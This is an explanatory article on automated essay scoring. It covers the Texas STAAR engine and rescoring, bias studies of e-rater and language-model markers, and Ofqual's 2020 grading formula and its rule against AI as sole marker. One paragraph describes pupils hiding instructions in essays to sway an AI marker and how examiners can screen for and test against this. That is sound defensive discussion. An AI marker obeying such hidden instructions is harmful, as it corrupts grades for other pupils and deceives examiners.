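Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years showing how easily essay-scoring engines could be fooled. In 2014 he and a group of students built BABEL, a program that took up to three keywords and produced grammatical gibberish full of long, rare words. Its essays earned high marks from commercial engines, including the e-rater service that ETS sold for GRE practice.

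Perelman had found a real weakness in the engines, but he had not shown that gibberish would earn a high score on the GRE itself. A person read every GRE essay, and a second person read it if the first reader and the engine disagreed widely. People now read only a sample of TOEFL essays, so the engine has to detect nonsense in the rest by itself. ETS researchers described a filter for BABEL essays in 2018.

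The Texas engine gives an essay zero, without sending it to a person, if it has eight words or fewer, is mostly repeated text, or copies 80% of its text from the question or reading passage. It sends an essay to a person if too much of the vocabulary did not appear in the answers used to train it. This check gives longer words more weight, so the long, rare words in a BABEL essay would count heavily. Because the engine and human markers agree very often on answers flagged this way, Cambium has suggested it might stop sending them to people. That would save money, but a pupil with an unusually rich vocabulary would lose a human reader.

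A modern language model would probably recognise BABEL's output as nonsense. Fluent essays with little thought in them are harder to deal with, and language models can now write them in seconds. ETS has compared how e-rater and trained people mark AI-written GRE essays. It considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing, since supervised tests can restrict access to AI tools.

### The zeros in Texas

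Texas began using its automated scoring engine in December 2023, and about eight in ten written answers on the English II exam scored zero. The previous spring, when people did all the marking, about a quarter scored zero, according to Texas AFT, a teachers' union. State officials replied that many pupils who take the test in autumn are retaking it after failing. The Texas Education Agency also distinguishes the change in marking from a redesign of the test, which had changed the essays and their scoring rules.

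The random sample from spring 2024 supports the state. The engine's average score was higher than the human average on four of the eight essay questions and lower on the other four. The difference was never much more than 0.2 points out of 10, so the engine was not generally harsher than people that spring.

But Cambium left out of this comparison any essay that the engine or a person had flagged as blank, copied or otherwise unscorable. About 10% of all essays, and 16% in third grade, got an automatic zero that no person checked. Most of these were too short or largely copied. A person would surely have given a blank page zero too, but an essay by a nine-year-old who quotes most of a passage and then makes a point about it is harder to score. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) implies that people read flagged answers, but according to the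 2024 technical report, six of the nine kinds of flag do not lead to a human reading.

The marking rules also produce zeros. An essay that gets no points for ideas automatically gets none for conventions, however good its spelling, whether a person or the engine marks it. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a teachers' association, reported that about half of third-graders scored zero on the essay in spring 2026 and none scored 9 or 10. The engine can't fully explain these scores. People mark at least a quarter of the answers and their marks are final, so they evidently gave no 9s or 10s either.

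### What rescoring can prove

Schools and parents can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Re-marking raised more than 13,300 scores in the latest round, or 21% of those submitted.

As with challenges in baseball, the share of challenged scores that rise is not an error rate, because districts choose answers that look wrong. The state does not lower scores on review, so only increases appear. In 2024, the engine and human markers gave different totals for ideas on 41% to 51% of the random sample. If the human total was higher in about half of those cases, re-marking even randomly chosen essays would raise the scores of 20% to 25% of them. The state's preferred figure, that fewer than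 0.5% of all answers changed, is not an error rate either, because nobody re-marked most of the others.

Of the marks that rose in 2026, people had given 42% and the engine 58%. People marked only 28% of all answers in 2024, so their marks seem to have been raised at a higher rate than the engine's. This doesn't mean they are worse markers, because they get many of the borderline answers.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by chance and selection. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring statewide. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and nearly 40% of the pupils gained at least four points out of ten. Automatic zeros are one possible cause, since they were most common in third grade the year before and a re-marked zero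 can rise by many points. The state could find out by having several people mark a random set of these essays without knowing the first score.

In July 2025, a Texas court rejected a lawsuit by school districts. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is correct, though scores from several independent markers would be better evidence of the right score than one marker's.

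Rescoring moved seven pupils at one Dallas high school from failing their English exam to passing it, and it raised some schools in Arlington by a whole grade in the state's ratings. Each unsuccessful rescoring request cost $50 in 2025, and the Dallas school's principal doubted that many parents there would risk the money. A pupil's chance of a second reading can therefore depend on whether the district will pay.

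Since December 2025, Texas has automatically sent essays to people for re-marking if the pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The state adopted this practice before a new law required it. This uses human markers sensibly, because a small error matters most near a boundary. But a pupil who gets zero for an essay worth six points may be too far below the boundary to qualify.

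### Cost and speed

Texas turned to the scoring engine when its redesigned test added far more written answers. Officials estimate that marking them all by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. The state cut the number of markers by roughly two thirds, though reports differ on the figures. The Texas Tribune reported a drop from about 6,000 temporary markers to fewer than 2,000, while the state told The Austin Chronicle that it had cut hiring by almost 10,000, from about 15,000, and saved $9.8 million.

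The GRE's rules save less, because ETS still pays someone to read every essay, while Massachusetts needs only about a tenth as many human readings in its lower grades as in grade 10. Speed follows a similar pattern. ETS promises TOEFL scores within 72 hours, while GRE scores take 8 to 10 days. Massachusetts DESE's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) listed faster results as a benefit years before the Lowell error. In Texas the first results also come sooner, but pupils who appeal may wait until weeks after the school year ends.

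Some of the cost also moves to school districts. If the $50 fee still applied in 2026, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests would have cost them about $2.6 million, around a quarter of the saving the state reported.

Having a person read every automatic zero would cost much less than returning to full human marking. The state's estimate works out at $2 to $3 for each answer that the engine alone marked in 2024. At that price, having one person read each of the roughly 320,000 essays with automatic zeros would cost less than $1 million. The true figure could be higher because essays take longer to read than short answers.

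## Experiments on bias and error in AI marking

AI marks can closely match human marks overall and still be biased against one group, so researchers test for bias in two main ways. They compare AI and human marks on the same essays for each group, or they change the information the AI is given about the writer and have it mark the same essay again.

### What each test can prove

Comparing AI and human marks shows how much a group would gain or lose if the AI replaced the human markers, but not which marks are right. Suppose a group's essays deserve an average of 4.0, but prejudiced markers give them 3.5. An AI that copies the prejudice will also give 3.5 and look fair, while an unbiased AI will give 4.0 and seem to favour the group.

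Changing only the writer's identity avoids this problem, because it needs no human mark. If the same essays repeatedly get lower marks under one name than under another, the name must be the cause. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used this method to test for gender bias on 600 essays, though it examined written feedback rather than marks. One experiment changed gendered words in the essay, and the other changed the information the model received about the writer.

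This design is weak because a school may never tell the AI a pupil's race or gender. The choice of cue also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and others, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could even point to opposite biases. Rewriting an essay in another dialect is also a problem, because the new version may simply be worse.

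*Content vs. Form* (2026) used language models to rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its arguments, to estimate how much of the score gap between groups was real. The scores of pupils from richer and poorer backgrounds differed by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The study attributed 69% of this gap to content, 26% to style and 5%, or about 0.03 points, to different standards of evaluation.

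### How e-rater scored different countries and ethnic groups

Researchers reported in 1999 that ETS's e-rater engine scored Chinese speakers higher than human markers did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, includes later results. The figures below, on a six-point scale, are for GRE essays from 2009 and 2010 in which candidates discussed a general issue.

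| Writers | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.04 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.03 |

Most of these differences are tiny, and the researchers found no gender gap that concerned them. On the GRE's other essay, which asks candidates to evaluate an argument, African Americans in an earlier sample averaged 3.3 from human markers and 3.1 from e-rater.

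In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) found the result for China puzzling because candidates in Taiwan speak the same language but showed no such gap between human and e-rater scores. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China taught candidates to memorise long passages of correct but generic English, which human markers noticed and e-rater did not. The gap was smaller on the argument essay, where a memorised passage is harder to fit in, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

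Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, had experts re-mark 403 of the essays on which e-rater and people differed most. They concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. Candidates in China wrote longer essays than average, with more errors but more sophisticated vocabulary. E-rater added up weighted features, so length could make up for bad grammar, whereas human markers seemed to apply rules more like "if the errors are this serious, the essay can't get a 4".

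The human marks may also have been partly at fault. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced human markers. They also reported that using e-rater only as a check had protected candidates from these differences.

### GPT-4o on American pupils' essays

In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the human markers' scoring guide but no marked examples. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, GPT-4o gave an average mark of 2.8 out of 6, while the human markers gave 3.7. Asian American pupils averaged about 1.1 points lower from GPT-4o than from the human markers (3.2 compared with 4.3), while white, Black and Hispanic pupils each averaged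 about 0.9 points lower.

Johnson and Zhang could not explain the extra loss for Asian American pupils. One possible cause is that GPT-4o rarely gave high marks. People awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three, and Asian American pupils had the highest average from human markers. If a marker's scores rose by only two thirds of a point for each extra point people gave, groups with higher averages would lose more, whatever their ethnicity. The overall average of 3.7 would fall to 2.8, for example, while an average of 4.3 would fall to 3.2.

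This explanation doesn't fit all the figures, though. A reader commented under the article that GPT-4o's marks were 77% of the human marks for white pupils and 73% for Black and Hispanic pupils. Since all three groups lost about 0.9 points, Black and Hispanic pupils must have had lower average marks from the human markers, so they should have lost less than white pupils if the only cause were that GPT-4o gives too few high marks.

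### Telling the model who wrote the essay

In an early experiment, described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different pupil profiles. Mentions of a low income or a struggling public school tended to lower the score. The order of the prompts in a conversation also affected scores, apparently because the model compared each pupil with the previous ones.

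*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT model scored a third-grade essay higher when the prompt called the pupil "White" than when it said "Black". One essay cannot show how large the effect is on average, and the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

A stricter test outside education found no significant effect of names. In a study that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also describes, Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. They chose 36 comparisons in advance, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without such a correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking changed the results about as much as the names did. The finding may not apply to essay marking, but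 it is a reason to distrust small, unplanned experiments that report name bias.

### Second-language writers

An essay can reveal its writer's background even when it carries no name. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether the writers of about 5,600 American school essays were native English speakers. GPT-4o marked the essays in separate sessions.

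GPT-4o guessed correctly whether a writer was a native speaker 82% of the time on average. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have scored higher. But on the one topic with many non-native writers (374 of 1,498), GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native", so it had some ability to tell the two groups apart.

When GPT-4o had guessed the writer's background correctly, its marking errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, and when it had not, they were slightly smaller. This measure ignores whether a mark was too high or too low, so it doesn't show that non-native writers lost marks. Nor does it show that recognising them caused the larger errors, since the essays that reveal a second-language writer may also be the hardest to mark. Gender made almost no difference.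 Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Yancey and others, in which GPT-4's bias didn't vary significantly by gender or first language.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a much larger sample of second-language writers, with 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 for each of eleven first languages. Gayed trained Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B on 480 other marked essays and then had it score the sample. ETS had released only a low, medium or high band for each essay. Within every band, the model scored native speakers of four European languages higher than native speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a scale up to 5. Differences in the languages' shares of the training essays did not explain the gap.

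Gayed offers two explanations. The model may react to features of East Asian writers' English that the marking criteria don't penalise, or the European essays may be better within each broad band. A rough calculation suggests that both could be true. If each group's scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of low, medium and high essays, the European writers should lead by about 0.02 points within the low band, 0.09 within the medium and 0.21 within the high. Real differences in quality could explain most of the gap in the high band but little in the low one. Random errors in the human marks might account for some of the remainder.

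E-rater overrated essays from mainland China, while Gemma seems to underrate Chinese speakers relative to Europeans. A school therefore can't assume that a newer engine has the same bias as the old one, or that it has no bias because an earlier test found none.

### Dialect, informal writing and disability

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions and then reworded each in three ways. One version of an algebra answer ended "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". They told two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to mark the answers out of 10 on content only, ignoring grammar and style.

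| Change to the essay | Llama's average deduction | Qwen's average deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, eleven of twelve comparisons showed no significant penalty. The exception was Qwen, which took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The contrast with essays is plausible, since a model can check that *x* = 4 however the pupil phrases it. But there were only 20 essay questions, and the researchers report no human marks for the reworded versions. Some of the 1.90-point penalty may have arisen because rewording the arguments in slang made them vaguer.

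The evidence on African American English comes from tasks close to marking. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score text to train other models. They matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream white English, and often scored the latter higher. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favoured standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in dialect. A model with this preference might well mark down an essay in dialect, but neither study measured that. Deducting marks for dialect may be valid in a test of formal English, but not in a history exam.

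Researchers have paid less attention to disability. In *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016) compared marks for students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but results from an older engine are weak evidence about current language models. The penalties for spelling errors in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment suggest that dyslexic pupils could lose marks even when an examiner tells the model to ignore spelling, though the experiment did not test essays by dyslexic pupils.

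### How half a mark disappears in the average

Suppose 1,000 pupils write an essay marked out of 6. The pass mark is 3, and the marks have a standard deviation of 1. An AI gives 900 pupils exactly the mark a careful panel would give. It gives the other 100, all second-language writers, half a mark less than the panel would.

| Panel's mark | Second-language writers | AI's mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
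| 2.5 or lower | 26 | 2.0 or lower | Fail either way |
| 3.0 | 18 | 2.5 | Fail instead of passing |
| 3.5 or higher | 56 | 3.0 or higher | Pass either way |

The AI and the panel agree exactly on 90% of essays, and quadratic weighted kappa is about 0.99. The overall average falls by 0.05 marks, well within the limit of 0.15 standard deviations that ETS set for e-rater. But almost a quarter of the second-language writers who should pass now fail (18 of 74). The AI would exceed ETS's separate limit of 0.10 standard deviations for each group, because this group's average is 0.5 marks too low.

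Gayed's results show the same thing in real essays. Gemma matched the ETS band slightly more often for Japanese speakers (79.1%) than for German speakers (76.5%). But if a university accepted only the high band, using Gemma's marks would exclude 48% of the Japanese speakers whom ETS had placed there, compared with 14% of the German speakers. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the essays, since the Japanese speakers in the high band were probably closer to its lower edge.

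### Errors that can affect any pupil

A language model can give the same essay different marks because it usually generates text partly at random. Developers can turn most of this randomness off, as Gayed did. According to his review of earlier work, GPT-3's repeated marks for TOEFL essays agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68, but with the ETS bands at only 0.39. The editorial *ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* summarises a study in which GPT-4 did much better on economics answers, with reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. A model's marking can also change over months. Gayed cites a study by Pack and others in which GPT-4's agreement with human markers declined between two dates, perhaps because OpenAI had updated it.

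Bunching in the middle of the scale is better documented. Gemma rated 42% of the low-scoring essays and 27% of the high-scoring ones as medium. Training a model to keep its average error small can encourage this, because a middling mark is rarely far wrong. But bunching is a problem when awarding scholarships, where the difference between a 5 and a 6 may matter most.

The evidence on length and polish is mixed. E-rater overvalued length, but *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* found no preference for long answers when GPT-4 ranked students' answers, and none for GPT-written answers. But GPT-4.1 favoured the AI-assisted research proposals mentioned earlier. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ, but an examiner can't take the GPT-4 result as proof that another model marks AI-written essays fairly.

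Instructions hidden in an essay can influence an AI marker because a language model receives both the examiner's instructions and the pupil's essay as text, and may not keep them apart. A pupil who hides instructions this way doesn't have to imitate good writing. Examiners can screen answers for text addressed to the marker and send suspicious ones to a person. They should also test the system on answers with hidden instructions before using it, since telling a model to ignore those instructions may not be enough.

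### Which remedies help

**Clearer criteria** have not removed the group differences. Gayed gave models the full marking criteria, as did Yang and colleagues, and Jadhav and colleagues explicitly ruled out penalties for style.

**Example essays** seem to improve accuracy more than fairness. Yang and colleagues included one strong, one medium and one weak essay, and averaged five runs with reworded prompts, but the larger errors for second-language writers remained. Gayed's 480 training essays helped Gemma reach a kappa of 0.70 on essays where GPT-3, without training, had reached 0.39, but the gap between European and East Asian writers remained. Choosing the training essays differently may do more for fairness. Badola, Zhang and Li report in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that adding AI-generated essays for under-represented groups can reduce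 bias.

Combining marks from several models, as in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), can cancel errors that differ between the models, but not a bias they share. Averaging Llama's and Qwen's marks would still have lowered an informal essay's mark by 1.55 points.

Removing names and profiles is easy, and it prevents any bias that depends on them. Marking each essay in a new conversation also prevents comparisons with earlier pupils. Neither step removes clues to pupils' backgrounds from the writing itself. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (2024), Kwako and Ormerod, who work for Cambium, the supplier of Texas's marking engine, studied a model trained to mark school essays. According to Yang and colleagues, the model's internal representations contained information about pupils' backgrounds.

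**Audits by group** are the only remedy here that would reveal the loss in the worked example, though they don't correct any marks. They need enough essays to give a precise estimate. If human and AI marks for the same essay typically differ by 0.7 points, the average difference for a group of 32 has a margin of error of about 0.24 points, and for a group of 800 about 0.05. Five of the six topics in Yang and colleagues' study had 60 or fewer non-native writers, which may be why the results varied so much by topic. Audits also need repeating whenever the supplier changes the model. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) sets out methods for checking fairness, validity and reliability.

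Examiners must then act on what an audit finds. ETS responded to the gap for mainland China by keeping e-rater's score out of the GRE result and asking for a second human marker when e-rater and the first marker differed by more than half a point. The new TOEFL lacks that protection, since people review only a sample of the responses.

### Are human markers any better?

Human markers make large errors too. For 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, ETS used their marks from one sitting to predict the average of at least four human marks from the other.

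| Who marked each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person and e-rater, both counting | 77.7% |

So adding e-rater's score was at least as useful as adding a second person's. But averaging the scores would also have let e-rater's generous scores for candidates in mainland China affect their results. Bridgeman and his co-authors saw the gap as a reason to keep e-rater as a check, even though averaging was slightly more accurate overall.

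Nobody has shown that people are generally fairer than current models. Human markers may share a prejudice, in which case comparing a model's marks with theirs would either fail to reveal it or make the model look biased. When several people mark a pupil's work, their biases can partly cancel out, whereas a single model used nationwide applies the same bias to every essay. However, a model's bias is easier to find, because a researcher can run 10,000 essays through the model again with the names changed, but a human marker would soon recognise the essays.

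## England's exams and European law: rules that require human judgment

### The 2020 grading formula

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pupils normally take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and most university offers depend on A-level grades. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for the grade teachers thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then set most of the grades. It was not an AI marker, since it did not assess pupils' work, but Ofqual still refers to the public's reaction when it discusses AI marking.

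Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* calls the method the "direct centre-level performance" approach, a centre being a school or college. According to *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from the exam board Pearson, the method started with the grades that a school's pupils had achieved in the subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted them for any difference in earlier exam results between those pupils and the 2020 group, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

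The central step was

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*),

where *P* is the share of the 2020 group who should get a particular grade or better, and *C* is the share of the school's past pupils who did. The earlier exam results of the past pupils would have predicted a share of *p*, and those of the 2020 group predict *q*. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of the 2020 group with earlier results on record. Suppose 20% of past pupils got an A or better, *p* is 22%, *q* is 27% and *r* is 0.9. Then *P* is 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 24.5%, or about ten pupils in a group of 40. The tenth pupil in the ranking would get an A and the eleventh a B, whatever grades their teachers had proposed. Ofqual made a further adjustment to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

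In a large group, the teachers' grades had no weight. The teachers' ranking of their pupils decided who got the As, but the number of As depended largely on the results of former pupils.

Small groups were graded differently, because a school with three music pupils a year has too few to predict anything from. Where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, the teachers' grades stood. Between about five and fifteen entries, the teachers' grades counted for less as the group grew, and above that only the formula counted. This was statistically reasonable but unfair, because teachers had been generous on the whole and pupils in small groups kept the benefit. Private schools have more small groups, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

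When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade, and about 2% were higher. The formula was hardest on exceptional pupils in large groups at schools that had rarely had such pupils before. It's less clear that the formula was hardest on poorer pupils in general. Ofqual's *Annex Q* found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups, with larger reductions for richer pupils at A and A* and for poorer pupils at the lower grades.

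Four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula and gave every pupil the higher of the two grades. For the vast majority this was the teachers' grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Grades rose most in schools with weaker past results, which *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* attributes to those schools having more room to rise. But human grading did not help every disadvantaged group. GCSE pupils eligible for free school meals did slightly worse relative to others than in 2019, by 0.06 of a grade, according to the education magazine Tes.

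Being able to explain a grade is evidently not enough to make people accept it. Ofqual had published the formula in full, in a report of more than 300 pages, so a pupil could find out exactly why her grade had fallen. The reason was that other pupils had done badly at her school years before.

### What Ofqual forbids

In September 2023 Ofqual told exam boards that AI may not be the sole marker of a pupil's work, Tes' *Exams* reported. The rule follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications. The rule covers coursework that teachers mark for a qualification, but not ordinary homework, which Ofqual doesn't regulate.

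In *Principles of AI use in marking*, published in January 2026, Ofqual researcher Joanna Williamson sees good uses for AI in checking human marking and training markers, but finds no general case yet for letting it award marks in important exams. Ofqual's summary of her paper, *Using AI in marking* (2026), calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

The rule would clearly prevent an English board from copying Texas, where most answers have no human marker. Its other effects are less certain. Ofqual's formal wording bars AI as the "sole mechanism" for deciding a mark, but Williamson also writes that AI may not be the "sole or primary marker". This stricter wording might exclude a system whose marks a person looks over and nearly always approves.

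England also has practical reasons to be slower than Texas. According to Ofqual, more than 1.3 million students sat 1,430 question papers in the summer of 2025 and produced over 17 million scripts, and the boards fulfilled about 73,000 examiner contracts. Boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out first, so an engine that learns from marked answers would have none until the exam was over. A general-purpose language model avoids this problem, but most pupils still write by hand, and a computer has to turn the handwriting into text before it can mark it. Williamson warns that language models used for this can "correct" what they read. A pupil who misspelt a word could then gain a mark for spelling.

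### How often human markers agree

Exam boards check their markers with *seeds*, answers that senior examiners have already marked. Boards mix these in with ordinary scripts, and examiners do not know which they are. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) gives a typical seeding rate of about 5%. Boards compare each examiner's mark for a seed with the senior examiners' "definitive" mark to see how much they differ.

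Ofqual used such comparisons to estimate how likely a pupil is to get the grade that senior examiners would have given. The figure ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature, according to Ofqual's later *Marking consistency metrics*. The chance of getting that grade or an adjacent one was above 95% in every subject.

These figures can make the marking look worse than it is. Suppose an examiner's total for a paper typically differs from the definitive total by three marks (the standard deviation), and each grade is ten marks wide. A pupil in the middle of a grade has a 90% chance of getting the definitive grade, but a pupil on a boundary has a 50% chance. If pupils are spread evenly, 76% get the definitive grade and 24% don't, even though few examiners have made a serious mistake.

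*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, calculates that only about 20 in 100 candidates taking A levels in English language, English literature and history would get all three grades right. For mathematics, further mathematics and physics, the figure is 81. "Wrong" is too strong for some of these grades. Ofqual points out that an essay may have several legitimate marks, and that a candidate is somewhat more likely to get one of these than the definitive mark. A pupil may still miss a university place because of a one-grade difference.

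The figures are also old. Dennis Sherwood, a long-standing critic of exam grading, notes that Ofqual has published them for 14 subjects only once, in November 2018. Yet according to a 2017 board paper, it could produce such measures routinely. Replying to a parliamentary question, Ofqual defended marking in England as generally good and comparable with marking in other countries. That may be true, but finding out whether AI would do better requires current figures for human markers too.

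### Judgment

Williamson separates *reckoning*, which resembles calculation, from *judgment*, which involves deliberation. She describes academic judgment as thinking about what somebody else has thought, and argues that no current AI system does this. Even a poor human marker can understand the sentences in an answer.

Not every question requires human judgment during marking. If the answer is "oxygen", examiners use their judgment when they write the question and decide which misspellings to accept, and marking is then a matching task. For an essay, the marker has to weigh structure, accuracy and logic against a description of each level. The argument for human judgment is therefore strongest for essays, which are also where human marks vary most.

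That variation doesn't refute the argument, since good judges can differ. But it means a machine could come closer to the senior examiners' marks than an ordinary examiner does, whether or not it understands anything. In the example above, cutting the typical difference from three marks to two would raise the share of definitive grades from 76% to 84%. Williamson herself accepts that the established methods for testing whether marks are valid don't require a machine to think like a person.

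Understanding might still matter for accuracy when an answer is unusual. Williamson cites work by Lottridge and colleagues in which engines based on BERT, an early Google language model, gave undeserved marks to shuffled words and off-topic essays more readily than older engines did. Current models are much better than BERT at interpreting text, so this is weak evidence about them. The remaining argument is that pupils who have worked for years expect an expert to read what they write. This is a respectable reason for the rule, but it concerns what the exam system has promised, so more accurate AI marking would not address it.

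### Explanation

Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), objects in *Ofqual boss* that language models are "black boxes" whose designers can't easily say why an answer got a particular mark. A model can generate reasons if prompted, but Williamson cites research showing that these may not reflect how it produced the mark.

The objection that AI is opaque doesn't apply to every kind of AI. An expert can trace exactly how an older engine such as e-rater produced a score. Ofqual's rule also bars such an engine from being the sole marker, so opacity can't be the whole reason for the rule.

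People can't fully explain their own decisions either. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that critics hold machines to a standard of openness that no human meets. Jocelyn Maclure replies that this compares a machine with a lone individual, whereas important human decisions are made within institutions designed to catch individual failings. Exam marking fits his description well, with its training, mark schemes, seeds and reviews. But an exam board could apply many of the same checks to a machine, which weakens his reply. It could seed the machine's work and have senior examiners review samples.

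Williamson points out that Ofqual requires boards to take account of all the admissible evidence in a pupil's answer, but nobody can tell by inspecting a language model whether it based the mark on the first half alone. An exam board could test this by deleting or replacing the second half of many answers and seeing whether the marks change. That would show how the system usually behaves, but not why a particular pupil got 14 out of 25.

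### Fairness

Bauckham's evidence on fairness is Johnson and Zhang's GPT-4o study, in which Asian American pupils lost more marks than others. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains that examiners in England don't know who the student is or which school they attend, so only the writing could trigger a bias.

Random error and bias do different kinds of harm, so human unreliability need not weaken the fairness argument. With grades ten marks wide, the examiners in the earlier example give 24% of pupils a grade other than the definitive one, half too high and half too low. A perfectly consistent machine that took three marks too many off every paper by one group of pupils would lower the grades of 30% of that group and raise nobody's.

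Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who thinks the public tolerates random error better than bias because exams replaced patronage and bribery as a way of sharing out opportunities, and random error doesn't bring those back. This is a good argument against a biased machine, but not against one that has passed a proper test for bias on the exam in question. Human markers should have to pass the same test.

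If AI marks most essays and people mark the difficult ones, two pupils in the same exam may face slightly different standards. Williamson treats this as a risk to fairness even if both standards are sound.

### Appeals

Pupils in England can ask for a review of their marks. According to Tes, they or their schools challenged 4.6% of grades in 2025, down from 5.1% the year before. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported that Bauckham told MPs the system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

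This argument of Ofqual's is stronger than it first appears, because England limits what a reviewer can do. The reviewer may change a mark only to correct an error, and must leave it alone if a reasonable examiner could have given it, even if the reviewer would have given another. In Texas, by contrast, an examiner can mark the paper afresh and needs no explanation from the machine. An English reviewer has to decide whether somebody exercised academic judgment reasonably. If Williamson is right that a machine exercises none, the test would need rewriting before it could apply to a machine's marks.

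She also considers a harder case, in which a reviewer finds that the AI gave an answer a plainly wrong mark and nobody can discover why. A bad mark from a human examiner casts doubt on the scripts that examiner marked, perhaps a few hundred, but if the AI marked the whole country's scripts, one bad mark casts doubt on all of them. The board may then have to decide in August whether to have people mark everything again.

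The existing system protects pupils less than Ofqual's defence of it suggests. The right to a human review mainly protects them from clear mistakes. A pupil whose grade differs from the definitive one because two reasonable examiners disagree will usually lose the appeal.

### What boards and universities have tried

AI can help catch examiners' marking errors without awarding any marks. Tes (2024) reported that AQA would use that summer's GCSE and A-level data to see how closely AI marks matched those of senior examiners. The board hoped to detect "any aberrancy in the marking of particular individuals". Exam boards check examiners on roughly one answer in twenty, using "seeds" that senior examiners have already marked. With AI, they could compare marks on every answer. A senior examiner would then settle any disagreement, ideally without knowing which mark came from the AI.

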